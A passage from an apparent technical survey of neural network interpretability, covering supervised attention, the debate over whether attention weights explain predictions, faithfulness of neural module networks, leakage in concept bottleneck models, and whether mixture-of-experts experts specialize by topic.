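where T is the number of translated words and Aᵢⱼ is the GIZA++ alignment, scaled so that each word's links add up to 1. If GIZA++ links a word to a single source word, the penalty for it is about 0.1 when that source word has a weight of 0.9, and 2.3 when it has a weight of 0.1. This is intermediate supervision, like the extra term that forced the egg network to count trays, except that the labels come from an older program and contain its errors.

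The BLEU score on product titles rose from 18.6 to 21.3 with guided alignment and added information about product categories. Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, reported gains in both Chinese-to-English translation and alignment. Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, proposed much the same training, noting that ordinary attention learns without any explicit knowledge of alignment. Ghader and Monz call the results of such work mixed, since Chen and colleagues gained little outside product titles. Ghader and Monz suggest that guidance helps with nouns and placeholders, but that with verbs it takes attention weight away from context the network needs.

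Garg and colleagues avoided this conflict by supervising a single head in the fifth layer and leaving the others free. Trained with GIZA++ alignments as labels, that head reached an error rate of 16.0%, compared with 18.7% for GIZA++ itself, and translation did not get worse. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) reports that guided training also lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 16.0% when the labels were the neural model's own earlier alignments.

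These are good alignments, but they reveal little about how the model translated. Garg and colleagues supervised only one head so that the network would be free to use its result or rely on the other heads instead. The alignments also come from a separate run in which the decoder sees the entire translation, including the word it is aligning, which it doesn't yet have when it is translating. They can help a translator carry bold type over to the right words in a finished translation, but they don't show an auditor why the model chose a word.

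### Jain and Wallace: do the weights explain a prediction?

Many networks use attention for tasks other than translation. A classifier may read a film review, combine its hidden states using attention weights, and output the probability that the review is positive. Researchers began shading the words with the largest weights and presenting the shading as an explanation of the classifier's output. Jiwei Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". This goes further than what Bahdanau and colleagues had said, because it treats the weight on a hidden state as the importance of the word at that position.

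Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading on three kinds of task. On seven datasets, models chose between two classes, such as positive or negative film reviews, texts about hockey or baseball, and hospital discharge summaries with or without a diagnosis of diabetes. On others, they answered questions about a text, and on one they judged whether one sentence follows from another. The main model's encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, in which one LSTM reads forwards and another backwards, so every hidden state could include information from any word. For comparison, they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

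They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The *gradient* measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. *Leave-one-out* measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that both measures put 70% of word pairs in the same order.

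With the LSTM encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. With the word-by-word encoder, agreement with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace do not treat either measure as the truth, and they accept that many unimportant words in a long text could add noise to τ. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally higher than the agreement of either with attention. The contrast between encoders suggests that attention agrees less with these measures when hidden states mix information from many words, because the weight on a position then no longer applies to a single word.

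Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights in trained models while keeping the hidden states fixed. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had received most of the weight. In one negative review, where words such as "waste" had the largest weights, shuffling moved the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. Texts that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling changed those predictions a lot, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

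Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for questions. They measured the difference with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. The negative review kept its score of 0.01 when most of the weight moved from "waste" to "was". They concluded that a heat map of the original weights would be misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict.

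### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The search chose weights directly and separately for each text, without using the trained part of the network that normally computes them. This leaves a lot of freedom. Let αⱼ be the weight on hidden state j, and uⱼ the score that state would produce if it had all the weight. A two-class model then outputs a function of Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ. If three states have scores of 2, 4 and 6, putting half the weight on the first and half on the third gives the same output as putting all of it on the second. The average film review in the larger dataset has 179 words. Its weights must add up to 1 and keep the same weighted score, so they can change in 177 independent directions without affecting the output.

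A fairer opponent would be a complete model that produces different weights by its own computation on every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models on a loss that rewards the same predictions as the original and different attention weights:

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, KL measures how far the adversary's weights αₐ are from the original weights α_b, and λ sets how much that distance counts. They first checked whether each dataset needed attention by fixing all attention weights to be equal and retraining. On the two news datasets the score barely changed (0.964 to 0.960, and 0.942 to 0.934), so they excluded both.

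Their diagnostic test used a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. They fixed its attention weights in advance, taking them from different sources, and measured how well it learned the task. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, own learned weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
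|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews, full | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Ordinary training thus puts weight on words that are informative on their own. The adversary's weights did badly except on anaemia. The diabetes comparison is a little biased against the adversary, because its own score at that setting had already dropped to 0.690.

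But the retrained adversaries also supported Jain and Wallace. On all four datasets, a complete model could match the original's F1 score with an average divergence above 0.4. On full film reviews, one scored 0.905 with a divergence of 0.615, not far below the maximum. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the weights are easy to manipulate in most of these datasets, but argue that the search on single texts exaggerated how easy it is. They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. For texts without signs of diabetes, the weights varied a good deal, which makes the alternatives found by the search less surprising.

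The adversary's poor result in the simple network has another possible explanation. An LSTM can carry information about "waste" forward to the hidden state at "was", and the model can read it from there. Attention to "was" would then accurately show which hidden state the model used, but it would not help the simple network, which sees only the word "was" at that position. So the test shows whether the weights pick out informative words, but the LSTM may not have used those words to reach its prediction.

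### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The two papers rest on different ideas of what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which a person would accept as a reasonable justification, from a *faithful* one, which identifies what produced the output. A plausible explanation doesn't have to be unique, because a reader can find several justifications reasonable. Testing plausibility requires human judges, and neither paper used any. Jain and Wallace asked about faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that requiring a unique explanation is at least well defined for that purpose.

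It is still a strong demand. If a review contains both "waste" and "dreadful", and either word alone would have been enough for a negative verdict, an explanation that names only one is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace allow for this, but would want the model to highlight both. Finding other weights that lead to the same output doesn't show that the actual weights had no effect.

The shuffling test avoids the problem because it makes no assumption about how many good explanations there are. If 100 random reassignments of the weights typically leave the output almost unchanged, then the output for that text depended very little on which position received which weight, and the assignment was close to inert in the sense used earlier. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weight models suggest that this happens in some cases because the task hardly needed attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat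 this as a reason to exclude such datasets from the argument. For someone who relies on heat maps, it is a reason for more caution, because the shading looks the same whether or not the network needed attention.

None of this settles the older question of whether attention weights are good word alignments. Jain and Wallace did not test translation, and Garg and colleagues showed with their supervised attention head that a weight can be a good alignment without being a faithful explanation.

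### What later work made of the dispute

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, considered the matter open because they thought the 2019 reply had weakened the case against attention without showing that attention explains anything. They asked whether the weights rank hidden states, rather than words, by importance, which is closer to what Bahdanau and colleagues had claimed. They used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each model, they grouped the hidden states by the rank of their weight within each text, from largest to smallest, and estimated the mutual information between each group and the output.

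The 2014 form of attention, on top of a bidirectional LSTM, consistently gave larger weights to more informative hidden states. The scaled product of queries and keys, which transformers use, did so less reliably. When several weights were nearly equal, their order was a poor guide to which hidden states were more informative. Weights from adversarial training still followed the informative hidden states, as one would expect if the adversaries move content between positions and then attend to its new position. But mutual information measures association, not causal effect, so a hidden state may be informative without the output depending on it.

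Later interpretability research, described above, is relevant to this dispute in two ways. If an attention head responds to several unrelated things, even a faithful weight has no single meaning. And the correlations that both sides accepted in 2019 are weaker evidence than the shuffling, because the shuffling was an intervention.

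## Modules and concepts named in advance, from 2016

The dispute over attention weights was partly about what anyone had claimed about them. Neural module networks and concept bottleneck models leave less room for such disagreement, because their designers write down in advance what each intermediate value should be, and a person with the same picture or text can check it. Neural module networks have a named part for each step of a calculation, while concept bottleneck models have a named score for each fact that a prediction should rest on.

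### How one module can do another's job

The questions "How many black dogs are there?" and "Where is the dog?" both involve finding dogs. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, therefore built small networks, called *modules*, for jobs such as recognizing dogs or classifying colours, and assembled them into a different large network for each question. The first question becomes

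count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

which runs from the inside out. In a typical version for images, an object detector first proposes boxes around the things in the picture. The find module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, the filter module should keep only the black ones, and the count module turns the remaining probabilities into a number.

The designers choose the modules' names and connections. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) explains that they also specify each module's type of input and output, but that its exact behaviour comes from end-to-end training. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues also had the network learn how to assemble the modules, using only questions, their answers, and the pictures or databases the questions referred to. This is end-task training, so the error doesn't measure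 whether the find module located the dogs.

Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two of them black. If the modules work as intended, find gives the three boxes probabilities of 1, 1 and 1, filter changes them to 1, 1 and 0, and count returns 2. But find could output 1, 1 and 0 straight away, leaving filter nothing to do. The answer would still be 2, so training would not correct either module. Anyone who read the output of find[dogs] would then conclude that the network had missed a dog.

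The find module can get information about colour even when its only input word is "dogs". The word arrives as a vector from a transformer that has processed the whole sentence, so the vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" can already include the colour, bypassing the filter module.

### Checking the modules one by one

Earlier work had mostly judged modules by looking at a few examples. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues collected the correct output of every module for 536 image examples and 215 text examples. In the image task, the network judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of pictures. Annotators drew the boxes that each module should select, and the researchers used F1 to score the modules' choices against these boxes. The highest possible average F1 was 0.89, because the detector did not always propose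 a box where the annotator had drawn one. The networks received correct programs, so a misread sentence could not explain a wrong output.

Subramanian and colleagues call this measure *module-wise faithfulness*. It compares a module's output with human labels, so strictly speaking it tests whether the output matches the module's intended meaning. It also gives evidence about what produced the answer, but only if the later modules have no other source of information, which depended on how the researchers built the *count* module.

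The most flexible count module received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities. With it, the network judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, almost as many as a transformer without modules (71.7%), but its modules had an F1 of only 0.11. On average, 39% of the boxes that the modules selected were right, and they found 39% of the right boxes, so the low F1 means that these two shares were rarely high in the same example. Because the count module received the visual features, it could count correctly without correct output from the modules before it. In one case, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and count still returned the correct number, three.

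The simplest count module adds up the box probabilities. It has no access to the image, so any error in the count goes directly to find and filter as a training signal. But it counts twenty boxes with a 5% probability each as one object, and several overlapping boxes around the same dog as several dogs. A third version learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It has fewer than 300 adjustable numbers and does not receive the visual features.

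Subramanian and colleagues tried two further repairs. To keep the model from bypassing the filter module, they removed the other words of the sentence before computing the vector for "dogs". They also gave the find and filter modules intermediate supervision by first training them on another dataset, which had labelled boxes and questions such as "Are there any red cars?".

| Design | Sentences judged correctly | F1, all modules | F1, find | F1, filter | F1, relocate |
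|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Adding count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Merging count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Merging count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Merging count, supervised beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Merging count, both repairs | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
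| Highest possible | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The full set of repairs lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised the F1 from 0.11 to 0.47, still about half of what was possible. The two supervised modules improved most. The relocate module, which often has to find small things such as a tongue or spots, received no labels and did not improve. Even for find, the score depended heavily on the object. It averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, so someone checking the network's work could put some trust in find[dogs] but almost none in find[safety pin].

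Isolating the words changed what the find module searched for. In one picture of llamas, the version with full-sentence vectors selected none of them, presumably because the sentence contained the word "eating" and the module was searching for llamas that were eating. With the other words removed, the module selected the llamas.

### Better modules without a loss of accuracy

In the text task, the network answers questions about a passage, and each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words. A module's score is the sum of −log of the probability it places on each phrase it should select, and lower is better. If there is one correct phrase, a module that places half its probability there scores 0.69, and one that places 1% there scores 4.6.

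Here simple rules supplied labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. With this intermediate supervision, the average score for all modules improved from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the F1 of the final answers did not fall, going from 65.3 to 65.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The ordinary find module, which had no labels, also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6. Presumably a number module that works properly sends a more useful training signal back to the modules that supply its input.

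The average score also depended on which modules were available. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the modules for sorting and comparing, it worsened again, to 8.4. Without them, a question about the longest touchdown becomes just find[touchdown], and find has to select the longest one itself instead of returning them all. In a version that had to work out its own programs, adding a module that read the answer directly from the passage raised the F1 of the answers from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the average score of the other modules from 6.9 to 9.5. Questions that went to this module did not train the others.

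Good performance on new combinations of modules is not evidence that the modules do what their names say. Subramanian and colleagues found that modules that did their proper jobs helped with new combinations on text, but tended not to on images. For text, they trained a network on questions that involved maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. For images, they tested longer programs, programs with more filters, and new pairings of modules, and the network with the least faithful modules tended to do best. A possible reason for the difference is that the supervised text modules learned to find numbers, which minimums and maximums both require, whereas the flexible count module used on images could largely ignore an unfamiliar program and rely on the picture.

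### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks in two stages. The first stage g turns an input, such as an X-ray of a knee, into a score for each concept on a list that experts drew up, such as "bone spurs". The second stage f predicts the target, here the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone. The intended meaning is explicit, since the prediction "relies on the input x entirely through the bottleneck". A doctor should be able to see which findings led to the prediction and to correct a wrong score, which changes the prediction. (Experimenters later edited the rubrics and checklists of language models in much the same way.)

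These models have intermediate supervision from the start, because every training example comes with concept labels. *Joint* training minimizes

L = L_task + λ·L_concept

where λ sets how much the concept errors count. *Sequential* training fits g to the concept labels first and then fits f to the scores that g produces. *Independent* training also fits g to the labels, but fits f to the true concepts. All three versions had errors comparable to those of ordinary networks.

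The concept labels reward a score for being right about its concept. They don't penalize it for containing anything else, and a score between 0 and 1 has room for more than a yes or no. *Leakage* means that a concept score carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not. If C is the true concept, Ĉ its score and Y the answer, there is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates this from a second kind, in which a score carries information about other concepts.

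In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a simple case from four equally common clusters of points. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper half of the plane. Suppose g scores this concept by applying a sigmoid to the point's height.

| Height of cluster | True concept C | Score Ĉ | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
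| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Rounding the score always gives the right concept. Half the points in each half of the plane have Y = 1, so the concept doesn't help predict the answer Y, and I(C; Y) = 0. But each cluster has its own score, so at the cluster centres the score determines Y, and I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit. In the experiment the clusters were spread out, and a classifier that received the scores predicted Y with 86% accuracy. With rounded scores, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance.

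### The experiments of 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by narrowing the bottleneck to a single concept. They used about 36,000 knee X-rays with ten concepts and trained a separate joint model on each concept alone. These models predicted the arthritis grade with a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, while predictions from the true value of the same concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The single-concept models were almost as accurate as a joint model with all ten concepts, whose error was 0.42, so the concept score must have carried much more information than the concept itself.

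Independent training gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the comparison. It trains f only on true concepts, so f cannot learn to use leaked information. With all ten concepts, its error was 0.44, slightly above the 0.42 for joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only version that works as intended.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph affected each concept in a model that identifies birds. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, including under independent training. This suggests that g used more than the wing, but it is weaker evidence because they doubted whether such maps suit these models.

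Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage happens even without joint training to push information about the answer into the scores. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of pictures of handwritten digits, then trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was always "no". They then froze g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. f was right 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. A score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances, so the scores preserve part of the layout of the data. Concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked, and leaked more as their number grew.

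In a second experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model only two of the three as concepts. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. With only the true values of two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because when those two disagree the answer depends on the third. The model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't help much, because the unit did not reliably represent it and sometimes held information about the other two.

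These results make it risky to interpret f as a description of the world. Even if f gives "increased tremor" a large weight in diagnosing Parkinson's disease, the actual symptom may have little relation to the diagnosis in the data.

### Measuring leakage

On real data nobody knows the mutual information, so researchers have to estimate it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed

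I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. One classifier predicts the answer from the true concepts and another predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together, and the leakage is the difference between their average losses. This also catches a case that the simple inequality can miss. An inaccurate score may lose as much information about its concept as it gains from elsewhere, so that I(Ĉ; Y) is no higher than I(C; Y) although the score does leak. In tests on artificial data, the estimate generally fell as Makonnen and colleagues reduced the leakage. But it depended on the type of classifier, and was sometimes negative, which true mutual information can never be.

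Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, used a cruder test that needs only simple classifiers. They sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, then compared how well the true values of the first few concepts predicted the answer with how well the model's scores for those concepts did. If the scores for these supposedly irrelevant concepts predict the answer much better than the true values do, the scores leak information about it.

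Expert annotation is expensive, so many recent bottleneck models take their concept labels from a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. Debole and colleagues found on three datasets that these labels could differ noticeably from the experts' labels, even when experts had written the descriptions of the concepts. Models with poor concepts often still gave correct answers, and concept quality was not strongly correlated with answer accuracy. Accuracy on the final task is therefore a poor test of whether a model trained on these labels has learned the intended concepts.

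### Is leakage always a fault?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to contain its concept but does not limit what else the score contains. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. This also makes correcting a score unreliable, because the change may overwrite other information that f was using.

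Their remedy adds a third term to the loss, which penalizes any part of a score that the true concept doesn't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, this means pulling the unrounded score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and adding random noise to make small remaining differences hard to use. In the four-cluster example, the two upper clusters would end up with nearly the same score, so the answer could no longer be read from it.

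Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that a strict bottleneck is only as good as its list of concepts. Nobody can classify reptiles reliably from a list that leaves out scales, and real lists usually leave something out. A useful model then has to get the missing information from somewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Split the model's internal representation into the parts that a user overwrites when correcting a concept and a remainder R. The first condition, *sufficiency*, is

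I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

which means that the remainder holds everything in the input X that helps with the answer and is missing from the concepts. The second, *localisation*, is that what a concept says about the answer stays in the part that the user overwrites.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training loss for the model's error on the answer when all the concepts are set to their true values. The test model, which used 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units, correctly identified 73.3% of birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same concepts and no unnamed units. Their concept scores were about equally accurate. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different starting points. Without the extra term, the overlap was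 2.0.

So the leaky model gave most weight to much the same concepts. However, 500 small weights can add up to a large influence, and the extra 26 percentage points had to come from information that the 22 concept labels did not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain such a prediction, but argues that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than one of an inaccurate model. That is reasonable for a user who wants help with identification, but less satisfactory for an auditor who needs to rule out that the model used forbidden information, because the unnamed units could contain it.

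Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network without a penalty for wrong concept scores, but repeatedly overwrote a chosen set of its units with the true concept values during training. This overwriting brought the named concepts into training, and the units came to track them, with an average AUC of 0.81.

Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote a reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the two conditions are not enough. Correcting a concept can make the prediction much worse even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The second stage may have learned to use the unnamed units to offset a typical mistake in a concept's score. If a user corrects the score, the offset remains and pushes the answer the wrong way.

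This matters because users rarely correct every concept. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models with 50 concepts each and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the extra term from the earlier paper, correcting every concept reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Penalizing any step that increased the error lowered that share to 51.4% and barely changed accuracy (78.2% to 78.1%). The increase over making no corrections was usually small, and the new penalty cut its average peak by 93%.

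### Yes-or-no concepts and their cost

The crudest repair is to round every score, so that f receives only 0s and 1s. In the experiments of Lockhart and colleagues, this reduced accuracy to chance wherever the concepts were uninformative, but it also discarded legitimate uncertainty. In one of their datasets, the concept was impossible to determine for any point with Y = 0, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict Y, and rounding reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. They raised it back to 95.2% by running g many times with random units switched off and averaging the rounded results. The average shows how often g's rounded output changes between runs, without revealing the distance from the boundary. Mahinpei and colleagues had warned, though, that even a modest number of rounded concepts can together reveal more about the input than one would expect.

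*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) keeps the concepts binary and adds knowledge of which ones occur together. The model sorts images into unnamed groups, such as birds that are black all over, so correcting one concept also updates its estimates of the others. Because these links might cause a new kind of leakage, Park shuffled the concept labels between images and retrained the models. A model that relied on its concepts should then have scored at chance, since the labels no longer described the images. On a dataset with 100 classes, Park's model scored 1.0%, exactly chance, as did a plain model with binary concepts. A model that used continuous scores from a vision-language model reached 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels.

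The test was demanding because 892 binary concepts could easily have encoded 100 classes, and training on the answers favored such a code. It doesn't rule out subtler leakage with correct labels, such as consistently marking one concept wrongly for one species. In a second check, Park replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy rose, which suggests that the second stage was using the concepts according to their meanings.

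When the list of concepts was long, using binary scores lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all. Plain binary models identified 67.3% of birds from 112 concepts, against 67.5% with continuous scores, and Park's version reached 72.4%. On the 100-class dataset, the figures were 38.0%, 39.3% and 40.0%, in the same order. Accuracy fell much more in Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison, from 73.3% to 47.6%, with only 22 concepts. The models differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that how much accuracy is lost by keeping concept scores to their stated meaning depends largely on how much of the task the named concepts cover.

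## Experts and routers in mixture-of-experts models, from 2017

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains anywhere from a handful to thousands of sub-networks called "experts". Training determines what each expert does, whereas the designers of a neural module network give every module a job. In language models of this kind, a layer contains a set of experts and a *router*, which selects a few of them to run for each *token* (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). People often imagine the experts as specialists, with the router sending medical text to a medical expert and computer code to a programming expert.

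### How the router selects experts

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the form that most later models follow. The router multiplies a token's hidden state x by a matrix W of learned weights, which gives one score per expert. Leaving out some random noise that they added during training, the layer then computes

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ·Eᵢ(x)

G(x) = softmax(TopK(x·W))

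where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. TopK keeps the k highest scores and replaces the rest with −∞. The softmax turns those into shares of exactly 0, so the model can skip the experts concerned.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The layer runs the first two experts and adds their outputs with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified this by running only one expert per token and applying the softmax to all the scores before selecting the expert. With the scores above, the layer would output 0.64 times the first expert's output.

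Without a correction, training tends to favour a few experts, because an expert that receives more tokens improves faster and then receives still more. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model this way, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load. Designers therefore usually add a *load-balancing loss*. The version in *Switch Transformers* is

L = α·N·Σᵢ fᵢ·Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average share the router gives that expert before the selection, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. If every token had the scores in the example, all of them would go to the first expert, and N·Σ fᵢPᵢ would be 4 × 1 × 0.64, or about 2.6. With the tokens and shares spread evenly, it would be 1.

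This loss depends only on how much work each expert does, not on what kind. A layer could send all the legal tokens to one expert and all the medical tokens to another, or divide both at random, and the loss would be the same as long as the totals were even.

### Capacity or specialization

Shazeer and colleagues aimed to enlarge networks "without a proportional increase in computation", and Fedus and colleagues described their guiding principle as maximizing the number of weights in a simple and computationally efficient way. By that standard, the experts did what their designers intended. Shazeer and colleagues kept the computation per word roughly constant while raising the number of experts from 4 to 4,096, and perplexity fell by 24%.

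Neither design assigned a domain to any expert, and the 2017 paper presents specialization mainly as an observation. Shazeer and colleagues reported that experts became highly specialized "based on syntax and semantics", and printed examples for three of the 2,048 experts in a translation model. One of the three handled the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical". The examples were the inputs for which the router weighted each expert most heavily, and selecting them this way can make an expert look more consistent than it is.

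Later writers made specialization part of the experts' purpose. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) write in their survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* that each expert "can specialize in a certain domain, linguistic pattern, or modality". Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, describe a family of designs meant to give experts focused, non-overlapping knowledge. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) recommends sparse expert models for interpretation because anyone can "read off a small discrete set of integers" showing which experts processed an input.

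If experts turn out not to match domains, the 2017 and 2021 designs will still have done what their designers intended. The result would count against treating an expert's number as a topic label, and against designs whose designers promised separate areas of knowledge.

### Looking for topics, 2022 to 2024

*ST-MoE* (2022) traced tokens through a model with 32 experts per layer. Some experts in the encoder handled mostly punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers, but these are selected examples, and many other experts showed no clear pattern. The paper found no meaningful specialization in the decoder.

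A version trained on many languages had experts for numbers and for prepositions, with "for" and the French "pour" going to the same one, but it had no experts for particular languages, which many people would expect. *ST-MoE* attributes this to the load-balancing loss, which keeps all the experts in use. The loss applied to small groups of tokens, usually from two to four texts, each in a single language. If a group contains only English and Japanese, spreading it evenly over 32 experts forces every expert to process at least one of those languages, which works against specializing by language.

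Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts that specialized in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. Their model, Mixtral, has eight experts per layer and runs two for each token, so each token uses 13 billion of the model's 47 billion weights. To their surprise, the router distributed scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts over the experts in nearly the same way. Only a set of artificial mathematics problems differed slightly. They did find patterns related to the form of the text. For instance, the router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and it did the same with indentation.

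*OpenMoE* (2024) reports that routing depended on the identity of the token. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whether it came from "preferred" or "led". One expert processed "have", "has" and "had", while another processed "can", "will" and "would". Expert 21 mostly received "=", "and" and line breaks, which are common in both code and mathematics, and this made it look like a specialist in those subjects. The assignments formed early in training and then hardly changed.

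Later work limits this conclusion to part of the network. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) finds that token identity is the main influence on routing in the first layers, while routing in the middle layers clearly depends on context. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* had noted that lists of tokens could miss such effects, because a token's hidden state also includes information from the surrounding text.

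A model may also gain capacity without a carefully learned division of labour. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) concludes that the Switch Transformer's router behaved much like random routing, with or without the balancing loss. *ST-MoE* cites a design that assigns tokens to experts by a fixed random rule and performs about as well as learned routing. Experts can still differ under such a rule because each trains on its own set of tokens, but those sets are unlikely to match topics a person would recognise.

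### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing by the arrangement of hidden states. A router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Their first proposition makes this precise. In simplified notation, for tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂,

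‖h₁·W − h₂·W‖ ≤ s·d(h₁, h₂) + r

The left side is the distance between the two lists of scores. On the right, d is the distance between the hidden states along the main directions in which the data vary, s is the most the router can stretch such a distance, and r is a remainder, usually small, from all other directions.

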